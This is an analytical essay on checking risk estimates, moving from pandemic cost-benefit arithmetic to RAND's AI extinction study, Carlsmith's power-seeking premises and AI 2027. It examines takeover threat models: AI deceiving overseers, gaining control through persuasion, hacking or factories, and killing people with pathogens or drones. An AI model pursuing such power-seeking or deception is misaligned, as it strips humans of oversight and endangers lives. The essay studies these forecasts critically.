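Suppose that in 2019 a health ministry is considering a testing and tracing system that costs £200 million and lasts ten years. It puts the chance of a large outbreak in that time at 10%, expects the system to prevent 20% of the deaths, and values each death prevented at £2 million. The break-even number of deaths, *D*, is the cost divided by the other three numbers multiplied together:

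*D* = *C* / (*p* × *r* × *v*) = £200 million / (0.1 × 0.2 × £2 million) = 5,000

Here *C* is the cost, *p* the probability of the outbreak, *r* the share of deaths prevented and *v* the value of preventing one. If an outbreak would kill 200 people without the system, the expected benefit is £8 million and the ministry should turn the system down. If it would kill 820,000, the expected benefit is £32.8 billion. The ministry only has to decide whether an outbreak with a 10% chance of happening would kill more than 5,000 people, so it doesn't have to choose between these figures.

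The probability must be the chance of an outbreak of that size. If 10% is the chance of any outbreak, including small ones, the formula makes the system look better than it is.

The reviewer should also vary the inputs, since someone who favours the system could choose convenient ones. If the chance of an outbreak is only 5% and the system prevents only 5% of deaths, the break-even value rises to 40,000 deaths. That is still less than a fifth of the deaths Arbuthnot cited, which happened despite lockdowns. The calculation counts only deaths, so the break-even value would be lower if the system also prevented school closures.

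This method works best when the plausible impacts are all well above or well below the break-even value. If experts think a disease might kill between 2,000 and 10,000 people, and the break-even value is 5,000, the reviewer should say that the decision depends on a more precise estimate than anyone has.

### The objection that numbers give false precision

Many people distrust calculations like these for events that have never happened, because a guessed number looks like a measurement and people defer to it. The Harmon committee published some percentages that it called unrealistically precise.

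The objection also applies to considerations that have no number. In 1971 the legal scholar Laurence Tribe warned that mathematical evidence in a trial could overshadow "soft variables", which matter but are hard to quantify. In Britain, the figure of 200 deaths overshadowed the committee's warning that it couldn't estimate anything larger. Officials try to include soft variables in the risk register by scoring public outrage and damage to international relations from 0 to 5, but they combine these scores with the others into a single score, which makes it hard to see what the soft variables contributed.

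The usual reply is that a plan already relies on an assumed magnitude, so leaving out the number only hides the assumption. A ministry that turns down the £200 million system has acted as though an outbreak would kill fewer than 5,000 people. Stating that figure makes it easier for critics to dispute.

The reply is correct, but its supporters sometimes claim too much for it. It shows that the decision depends on whether the impact is above or below some level, but not that anyone knows what the impact would be. It therefore supports bounds and break-even values better than best estimates. If a best estimate is necessary, rounding it removes some of the false precision. The register's 840,000 deaths come from multiplying two round percentages by the population, and "somewhat under a million, if no countermeasure works" would serve planners just as well.

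When effects have no number, the reviewer has to describe them in words beside the total and say whether they could change the decision. Rounding doesn't help with these effects. Sensitivity auditing is also useful because it includes checking who decided what to count.

### Choosing a plan without one estimate

Sometimes the reviewer can report only that the impact might be small or enormous, and officials still have to act. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described a method for this situation, called robust decision making, in their 2003 RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts start with the plans, test each one against many possible futures, and look for a plan that does acceptably in most of them. Usually, analysts start by choosing the most likely future and then find the best plan for it.

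One common measure is regret, meaning how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done. Suppose a ministry can spend a fixed budget on influenza drugs, on contact tracing or on some of each. The table gives invented figures for deaths in three possible pandemics:

| Plan | Influenza | New coronavirus | Sexually transmitted infection | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
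| Influenza drugs | 60,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Contact tracing | 90,000 | 120,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Some of each | 70,000 | 135,000 | 28,000 | 15,000 |

Buying some of each is never the best plan, but it results in at most 15,000 deaths above the minimum possible. The ministry could choose it without agreeing on which pandemic is most likely.

A computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures. Analysts then look for what the bad results have in common, such as a disease that spreads before people have symptoms, and change the plan to deal with it. This resembles Assumption-Based Planning, except that the computer helps find the assumptions that would make the plan fail.

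The result still depends on which futures the analysts include. If they include only the influenza column, buying influenza drugs is the best plan and has no regret, which is close to the mistake British planners made. If they include every future, one very unlikely future with huge losses can determine the choice. Someone has to judge which futures are plausible enough to test, so the method reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it.

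### RAND's assessment for the American government

In 2022 Congress required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. RAND carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security, and Henry Willis and colleagues published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, and AI.

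The evidence allows different kinds of answer for different hazards. Craters, volcanic deposits and telescope surveys provide rough frequencies for impacts and eruptions of a given size, so a forecast can give both a likelihood and a level of damage. Past outbreaks offer some basis for estimating pandemics, and climate models for estimating warming. Models can also estimate the consequences of a nuclear war, but we have no comparable record for calculating its probability.

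RAND treated AI mainly as something that could make other dangers worse, for example by helping someone develop a pathogen or contributing to mistakes in a nuclear crisis. It did not give AI a likelihood and death toll like those available for an asteroid. AI has no record of past catastrophes, and its effects depend heavily on what people build and how they use it.

British officials similarly class AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that they assess separately from sudden emergencies. Departments have to show how AI could worsen the emergencies in the register.

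This approach avoids inventing a figure, and it suits cases where AI changes a hazard that analysts already understand. If AI made a pandemic twice as likely, the reviewer could keep the existing estimate of deaths and double the probability. The approach doesn't help with a claim that AI would cause a catastrophe larger than any known hazard, because there is no existing estimate to adjust. RAND examined the largest such claim, human extinction, in a separate study in 2025.

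## Checking whether AI extinction scenarios reach extinction

Human extinction is an unusually strict claim about total consequences, because a single group of survivors would make it false. Some people who warn about AI mean extinction literally. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the most likely outcome is "literally everyone on the planet dying".

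In the 2025 RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon checked whether an AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that it would be very hard, but they couldn't rule it out. Their critics mostly accept that people are hard to wipe out but say that RAND calculated the wrong total.

### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

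Writers on AI often use "catastrophe", "collapse" and "extinction" interchangeably. A catastrophe is usually a death toll above some threshold. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports forecasts in which the threshold is AI killing at least 10% of the world's population within five years, or about 800 million people today. Collapse means the failure of governments, trade and power supplies, so it has no fixed death toll. Extinction means that nobody is left.

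In those forecasts, the median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 2% and 0.4%. Quoting the chance of catastrophe as the chance of extinction therefore overstates it by a factor of four or five.

Collapse doesn't imply extinction either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people live all over the world and that some depend little on modern infrastructure, so an AI that destroyed global institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. Even a population too small or scattered to have children isn't extinct until its last member dies, which could take decades.

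Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction because it also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which could happen without any deaths.

### How RAND tested the claim

Vermeer, who led the study, explained its design in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively" an extinction threat, then tried to describe one. They assumed the AI intended to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

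This is a good way to audit a total because it separates the size of the harm from its likelihood, and because one scenario that clearly led to extinction would refute the hypothesis. A few scenarios that fell short wouldn't prove it, since another might succeed. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that only might lead to extinction wouldn't be enough.

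The team examined three threats that people commonly regard as existential:

| Route | Scale considered | Result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | All 12,000-plus warheads | Most likely falls short | People are too numerous and too dispersed |
| Pathogens | Lethality close to 100% | Plausible | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Potent greenhouse gases | A few hundred megatons | Possible | The AI would have to evade international monitoring |

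For nuclear war, the team supposed that an AI could launch every warhead held by all nine nuclear-armed countries. Vermeer expects survivors because the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and because there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The dinosaur comparison shows only that the ash would be below an amount that once caused extinctions, and a smaller amount might be enough. The famine estimates give some separate support. In the worst case that Xia and her colleagues modelled, more than 2 billion people survive, though that case uses little more than a third as many warheads as the team's scenario.

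The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports another RAND finding, that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because safeguards in the command systems prevent it. This claim about likelihood could become false if governments gave AI a role in nuclear decisions. The conclusion about survivors wouldn't change, because it already assumes every warhead is launched.

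Ordinary global warming also fell short of extinction, because people could move to places that were still habitable, even the poles. But industry can produce gases much more potent than carbon dioxide that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred million tons of these gases would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people. That is less than the weight of plastic people produce in a year.

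The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the gas was "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that they couldn't see how AI would be instrumental in it. The scenario's total effects therefore do reach extinction, but the step from the AI to the gas is missing. Vermeer's article doesn't give the temperature behind the claim, which a reviewer would still want to check.

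### What 99.99% lethality leaves

Pathogens were the hardest route to judge. Vermeer called a pandemic a plausible extinction threat in his article, but the study was more cautious. The team couldn't determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out.

The arithmetic shows why. If a share *d* of the world's *N* people die, the number of survivors is

*S* = *N* × (1 − *d*)

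With a population of 8 billion, this gives:

| Share killed | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 7.2 billion |
| 99% | 7.92 billion | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 7.9992 billion | 800,000 |
| 99.99996% | Almost 8 billion | About 3,000 |
| 100% | 8 billion | 0 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 3,000, an event would have to kill about 99.99996% of everyone alive. Killing 99.99% would leave 800,000 survivors, and more than 99.6% of them would also have to die to reach 3,000. This difference is easier to see in the number of survivors than in the percentages, so a reviewer should ask for the number of survivors whenever someone claims a scenario would kill nearly everyone.

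The share of the population killed also differs from a disease's lethality, which is the share of infected people who die. If a disease killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand, 8 million people would survive. RAND's team regarded isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction because making a disease more lethal doesn't affect people who never catch it.

The survivors' location matters too. If the 800,000 were spread evenly, with one person in 10,000 surviving everywhere, a city of 10 million would have 1,000 survivors, but only about one in ten villages of 1,000 people would have any. Many survivors might never find each other. If the 800,000 were instead whole communities that had escaped infection, they would have a far better chance of lasting. The minimum of a few thousand applies to people who can live and have children together, so it is less useful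 as a minimum for the whole planet.

RAND's team also recognised that testing one route at a time could miss a combination of them. They wrote that a capable adversary might use several methods together, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The share of people who survive a series of events is the product of the shares who survive each one. If 800,000 people survived one catastrophe, a second that killed 99% of them would leave 8,000, and a third that killed 90% of those would leave 800. None of the three events would cause extinction on its own in a population of 8 billion.

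Vermeer's team said that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society wasn't enough for their purposes, so a route that falls short of extinction could still kill 7.9992 billion people. Someone who reads that AI couldn't cause extinction through nuclear war learns almost nothing about how many people such a war would kill. A government planning for hospitals, food or shelter would need a separate estimate.

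### Four things an AI would need

Vermeer lists four capabilities and says that an AI without all of them would fail:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The last condition is demanding because an AI would have to go on killing after society began to collapse. RAND's team expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that killed most people quickly could therefore lose its electricity while isolated communities were still alive. But the assumption that infrastructure would shut down is vulnerable, since it depends on how much work machines can do without people. According to the study, an AI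 using the pathogen route would need either human help or generally capable robots.

The four capabilities probably aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities could understate the chance that an AI would have all four. For example, an AI that was very good at persuading people could use them to gain control of physical systems. If each capability had a 50% chance, multiplying would give about 6%, but the actual chance could be well above that.

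The first item, the AI's intent to cause extinction, differs from the others because the team assumed it at the start. They then concluded that none of their three scenarios would plausibly cause extinction unless someone was trying to. That may be right for those scenarios, but it doesn't cover every way people might die.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes one way AIs could cause extinction without wanting to kill anyone. If they took all effective power and then expanded industry without caring whether people survived, the expansion could eventually make the planet uninhabitable, and everyone would die as a by-product. The AIs would still have to be able to run that industry themselves, so this scenario removes only the first of RAND's requirements.

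### The objection that control comes first

A month after RAND's study came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, replied with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group argues that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone, but by showing enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. An AI might also avoid much of the resistance by manipulating what people believe, or pay people to do the work it needed.

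The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. The country surrendered afterwards. On this argument, an AI that had control could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan", so it would not need a single event that killed 8 billion people.

The Dutch ratio would mean about a million deaths worldwide. That figure deserves little weight because it leaves out everyone killed elsewhere in the invasion, and Germany already had an army in the country. Britain lost about ten times as large a share of its population to air raids and kept fighting. The Germans also lost control of the Netherlands five years later, so the example is little evidence of whether an AI's control would be permanent.

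The argument doesn't depend on the exact ratio, because taking control of people would almost certainly require fewer deaths than killing all of them. But it relies on that control being permanent. If people could recover control after ten years, the AI wouldn't have unlimited time, and RAND's question about what it could do in a short period would matter again.

One reader of the Observatory's post objected that it had unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods that could kill everyone. The reader added that loss of control wouldn't make nuclear weapons any more capable of killing everyone. Another commenter answered that control makes killing easier in general, and that an AI with lasting control could wait billions of years.

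The two sides also disagree about the choice of routes. The Observatory asks why a future AI that might be far more intelligent than RAND's researchers should limit itself to three routes they could think of. A commenter answered that even such an AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the obvious first step was to name a method RAND had missed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly told Scripps News that people need to be able to "prove or disprove" extinction claims.

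Both complaints have some force. Examining three routes to extinction doesn't cover every route, just as planners who counted only blast damage missed the damage from fire. But if a critic can always appeal to a method nobody has thought of, no calculation of deaths could count against the extinction claim. The Observatory accepts that its scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to settle it.

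### One event, or permanent loss of control

RAND and the Observatory are calculating different totals. RAND calculates how many people would be left after an event or a campaign of killing, which depends on factors such as population size, where people live and how long they could manage without trade. The Observatory calculates what would eventually happen to people who had permanently lost control, which depends mainly on the AI's goals and how long it has to pursue them.

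The period matters even more here than it did for nuclear war. Suppose that people under an AI's control faced a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, an invented figure. The chance that extinction had happened by year *T* would be

1 − 0.999^*T*

This gives 26% after 300 years, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000. "AI would cause extinction" could describe any of these. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance never changes, but an AI that decided to protect people might reduce it to almost zero.

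People might well die out over billions of years even without AI, so the Observatory's total needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. This comparison matters much less for deaths in the next century. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats avoiding extinction for a stated period and avoiding it indefinitely as separate questions, and a reviewer should do the same.

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs (ones that act against their developers' intentions) took over, there would be about a 25% chance that everyone would be dead within 300 years as a result. This is the sum of roughly 15% for industrial expansion, 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people, and 5% for the takeover itself. In the remaining 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die on average. That adds 26 percentage points to the expected share of people killed, bringing it to about half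 of everyone alive.

He calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and the inputs are guesses, but he shows which of them matter. He thinks that keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. Even a slight wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough, and he puts the chance of this at about 70%. The difficulty of killing the last few thousand people, which determines RAND's result, has little effect on his calculation, so a critic who wanted to change his answer would have to argue about the AIs' motives.

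His definition of death also needs checking, because it includes changing people without their consent so drastically that they become, in effect, someone else. If this happened to everyone, he could count humanity as extinct when RAND's researchers would still count 8 billion people alive.

An expected toll of one half doesn't mean that half the population is likely to die, as with the average toll of pandemics. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people who saw the planet becoming uninhabitable would fight back, and the AIs would then either lose or remove the threat. He puts expected deaths after a takeover at around 89%, but this isn't the probability of extinction, because he groups extinction with cases in which AIs keep a tiny remnant of humanity in captivity.

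Loss of control might also involve no deaths. Moon, the mathematician on RAND's extinction study, has since studied this with his colleague Benjamin Boudreaux in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), which uses the mathematics of group decisions. They call a coalition decisive if its members can settle a choice, and minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to do so. They track how many people and how many AIs belong to such coalitions over time. In the model's end state, one minimal coalition decides everything.

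In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from losing power to AIs. The AIs would have to agree to hand it back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be very costly. He also thinks there may be no clear moment when control is lost. The Decoder's *Study warns* describes similar work by a team led by Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas, who call the process "gradual disempowerment".

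A death toll would miss this outcome, even if it were permanent. The coalition measures can show that people no longer decide anything, but not whether they are alive and well in 300 years. A scenario that ends in extinction through loss of control therefore needs separate estimates of the loss of control and the deaths.

### What the choice of total changes

Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would reduce deaths from nuclear war, warming and pandemics, whoever caused them. They would do little about an AI that took control by other means, so someone persuaded by the Observatory would put far more weight on AI safety research.

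He also argues that AI development shouldn't be shut down, because people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This argument makes an assumption about the size of those benefits without quantifying them. If a shutdown lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent 8 million deaths in expectation among people now alive. Counting only lives, the shutdown would be worthwhile unless continued AI development would have saved more than 8 million people.

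The 0.1-point reduction is invented, but Vermeer's conclusion depends on a figure like it, and he gives none. The Observatory makes the same omission when it calls waiting for more evidence irresponsible without giving a figure for the losses a pause would cause.

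## Checking forecasts of AI takeover

The Existential Risk Observatory's argument about permanent loss of control requires an estimate of how likely that loss is. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave one of the most detailed estimates. He split the case for the danger into six premises, gave each a probability, and got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how a takeover might unfold over a few years. Both works contain many numbers, but few concern the size of the harm.

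### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He worries that they will seek power in ways nobody intended.

In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, published superforecasters' estimates for the same premises. Carlsmith discussed them in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows his probabilities and their medians:

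| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
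| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance of disempowerment in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. The premises therefore don't have to be independent for the multiplication to be valid:

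0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable". It ranged from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high values. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises in his note, so a reader can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about. Doubling the probability of premise 5 to 80% would have been enough, as would doubling that of premise 3.

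### The premises about scale

The first three premises concern whether people will build dangerous systems, and the last three concern how much harm follows. Only premise 4 includes an amount, a threshold of $1 trillion in damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so a disaster can do about sixteen times that much damage without anyone losing control of the world.

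Premise 5 has to cover the remaining steps to AI takeover. To support it, Carlsmith lists ways an AI might gain power, such as hacking, buying computing power, taking over automated factories, and paying or threatening people. He discusses what might limit each one, but doesn't estimate how much computing power or how many factories an AI would need to disempower everyone. He gives the premise an explicit probability of 40%, but that number rests on an unquantified assumption about how much power is enough.

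None of Carlsmith's premises includes a number of deaths. His 5% is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which need not kill anyone, and he notes that an AI could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services. A reviewer could estimate a rough death toll using Greenblatt's guess that about half of everyone alive would die after a takeover. Carlsmith's first five premises give a 5.4% chance of disempowerment, so the expected toll would be 2.7% of 8 billion people, or about 216 million. Both inputs are guesses, and Greenblatt's covers up to 300 years.

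Carlsmith's probability of existential catastrophe is 25 times the superforecasters', and nearly all of the difference comes from the last two premises, which cover whether a trillion-dollar disaster would become an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith puts the chance of that at 38%, and the superforecasters put it at 2%. They nearly agree on how likely the disaster itself is. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives 13.5% on Carlsmith's figures and 10.4% on the superforecasters'.

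Changing only those premises in Carlsmith's calculation gives:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 5 at the superforecasters' 5% | 0.6% |
| Premise 6 at the superforecasters' 40% | 2.2% |
| Both of these | 0.3% |
| Premise 5 at 95%, the figure Kokotajlo gave when he reviewed the report | 12% |

Premise 6 differs from the others because someone who thinks AIs might make good use of the future could give it a low probability without disagreeing about what will happen. Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics, which is one reason he didn't defer to the superforecasters on it. A reviewer should report the chance of disempowerment separately, so that readers can apply their own values to it.

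The trillion-dollar threshold, by contrast, shouldn't affect the overall probability. Suppose Carlsmith had set it at $10 trillion, and half of the trillion-dollar disasters would reach that level. Premise 4 would fall to 32.5%, but premise 5 would rise to 80%, because any disaster that disempowered humanity would pass both thresholds. A critic who raised the threshold but left premise 5 at 40% would wrongly halve the overall probability.

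### From 0.00002% to 77%

Open Philanthropy also invited reviews of the report, and Carlsmith collected them in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Among the twelve he could summarise publicly, the overall estimates range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to at least 77% (Nate Soares), and half are 2% or lower. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who later worked on AI 2027, gave 65% and 30%.

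Scale explains only part of this spread. Thorstad gave premise 5 only 0.5%, but he differed most from Carlsmith on premise 3, which he put at 0.1%. Replacing that with Carlsmith's 40% would make Thorstad's total 400 times higher, but still under 0.01%.

The superforecasters' overall estimates also depend on the scope of the question. Asked directly, they gave a 1% chance that all six premises would come true by 2070. In a separate question about AI getting out of control, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by then, so those cases alone contribute 2.4 percentage points to the overall risk by 2200. Someone could accurately quote 1%, 2.4% or 6% as the superforecasters' view if they included the conditions for that figure.

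Carlsmith said the superforecasters had changed his view only somewhat. Their written arguments mostly hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their track record as a guide to questions decades away.

### Does multiplying steps make the answer too low?

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objected to the method as well as the numbers. He argued that people like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near 50%. With *n* steps, that pushes the combined probability towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspected that the method had largely produced it.

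He then showed that an equally moderate forecaster could get the opposite result by splitting survival, instead of catastrophe, into required conditions. Suppose people survive only if they have at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%), and researchers are careful and competent (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. The figures were illustrative, not his own estimates.

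Carlsmith replied that this assumes survival requires all three conditions, which it probably doesn't. For instance, a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve a fairly easy problem, and people might survive even with less than 20 years to prepare. He thinks an argument should have as many steps as the event requires. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them is a product of small probabilities, and merging the steps wouldn't make the event more likely.

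He had also written a version with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. That is weak evidence against the bias, because he already knew his first answer and, as he admitted, was used to thinking in six steps.

A better test is to compare the product of people's probabilities for the premises with their direct estimates of the conclusion. Ben Garfinkel's probabilities multiplied to 0.4%, but he wrote in a comment on Carlsmith's collection of reviews that he would have expected closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiplied to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiplied to 0.2%, compared with their direct estimate of 1%. In all three cases the direct estimate was higher, as Soares predicted. The last gap may be partly an artefact, though, because the median for each premise can come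 from a different person, and multiplying medians doesn't give the median of everyone's products. The direct estimates also aren't necessarily more accurate. Carlsmith points out that forecasting a conclusion directly can hide the steps it requires.

The two men also disagreed about the link between premises 4 and 5. Soares thought that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the first disaster of that size would probably be the last. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this argument and had considered raising premise 5. But he could also imagine an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before humans regained control. He thought this would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that kept building large computing clusters. Soares doubted that governments would learn from smaller disasters.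 He cited Covid-19, which he saw as a warning about engineered diseases that drew a weak response. Carlsmith cited Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, after which some countries greatly reduced their use of nuclear power. To defend a figure for premise 5, a forecaster has to take a position on these cases.

### Steps and routes that may be missing

Critics have also argued that the list leaves out steps, which would make the 5% estimate too high. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines one possible missing step. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as money, influence and their own survival. Thorstad argues that the case for takeover needs a strong version of this idea, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. An audit would treat this as a claim about how much power an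 AI would seek, because power could be useful for almost any goal without an AI seeking enough of it to disempower humanity.

Carlsmith relies on the idea within premises 3 and 4, so a critic who added it as a seventh premise would also have to raise the probabilities of those two to avoid counting the same doubt twice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, treating as a separate step the claim that some systems will know they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use. Each new step can lower the final probability even when nobody seriously doubts that step. A reader of the reviews pointed out that ten extra steps at 99% each would reduce a forecast by about 10%.

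Leaving out routes to catastrophe makes a forecast too low. Carlsmith says his figure is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if some of his premises were false. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and told Soares he doubted that they made up anything near half of the risk.

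His total also excludes disasters in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or in which a misaligned system does harm without seeking power. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow category like this lowers the estimate and could give readers a false sense of security. In his review, Lifland gave 30% for the risk Carlsmith described but 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

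### What AI 2027 calculates and what it only narrates

AI 2027 came with separate forecasts that supported parts of the story. The parts about loss of control and deaths have much less behind them:

| Part of the scenario | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | A numerical forecast |
| Improvement in coding | A model of how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete will grow |
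| Faster AI research | A model of how much AI speeds up its own development |
| The AI's goals | A discussion of several possibilities |
| How people lose control | Narrative |
| How many people die | Narrative |

The story splits into two endings in late 2027. In one, the leading American company keeps racing against China, and its AI gains the government's trust while pursuing its own goals. In 2030 the AI spreads biological weapons that infect almost everyone, then kills the few survivors with drones. In the other ending, the company slows down and builds AI that it can monitor better, and humanity survives.

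The first ending gives no figure for the share of people infected, the number in remote places or the number of drones. If the weapons killed 99.99% of humanity, the drones would still have to find 800,000 people. It may be possible to fill in these numbers, but a reviewer can't test the arithmetic until someone does.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He accepted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thought specific ones were worth making even when each was unlikely. That is reasonable when the details can be checked against events, but in the ending they mostly make the story more vivid.

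### The dispute over the timeline model

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, is the most thorough criticism of AI 2027. It examines the part of the forecast with the most numbers, a model of only about 300 lines of code that estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder.

The model used a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, an unlimited number of doublings takes

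*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. That date doesn't depend on the current time horizon, so an AI that could only do one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon at the same time as one that could do an hour's work. A reviewer who varied only the current time horizon would never discover that the shape of the curve forces a rapid takeoff.

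*The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response to titotal, reports that its author distrusted the curve and gave it a probability of about zero when he ran the model himself. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly defends the forecasters, arguing that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match between the model and past data. Lifland acknowledged the model was flawed but thought it was better than the alternatives, and said that publishing it had let people like titotal find the problems.

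The team released a revised model on 8 June 2025, before titotal's critique appeared. titotal thought the revision addressed some of the objections but most still applied. On 31 December the AI Futures Project published another model, covering when advanced AI would arrive and how fast it would then improve.

The critique matters to anyone planning around 2027, but it has little bearing on the death toll, because setting the story five years later wouldn't change the biological weapons or the drones.

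### Grading the pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with what had happened so far. Their *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category to keep it from dominating the result.

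The results varied a great deal:

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June | October |

Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line on a graph the team had shared, which contained an error. So progress was either roughly on schedule or about a third slower than forecast, depending on which version of the forecast we compare it with.

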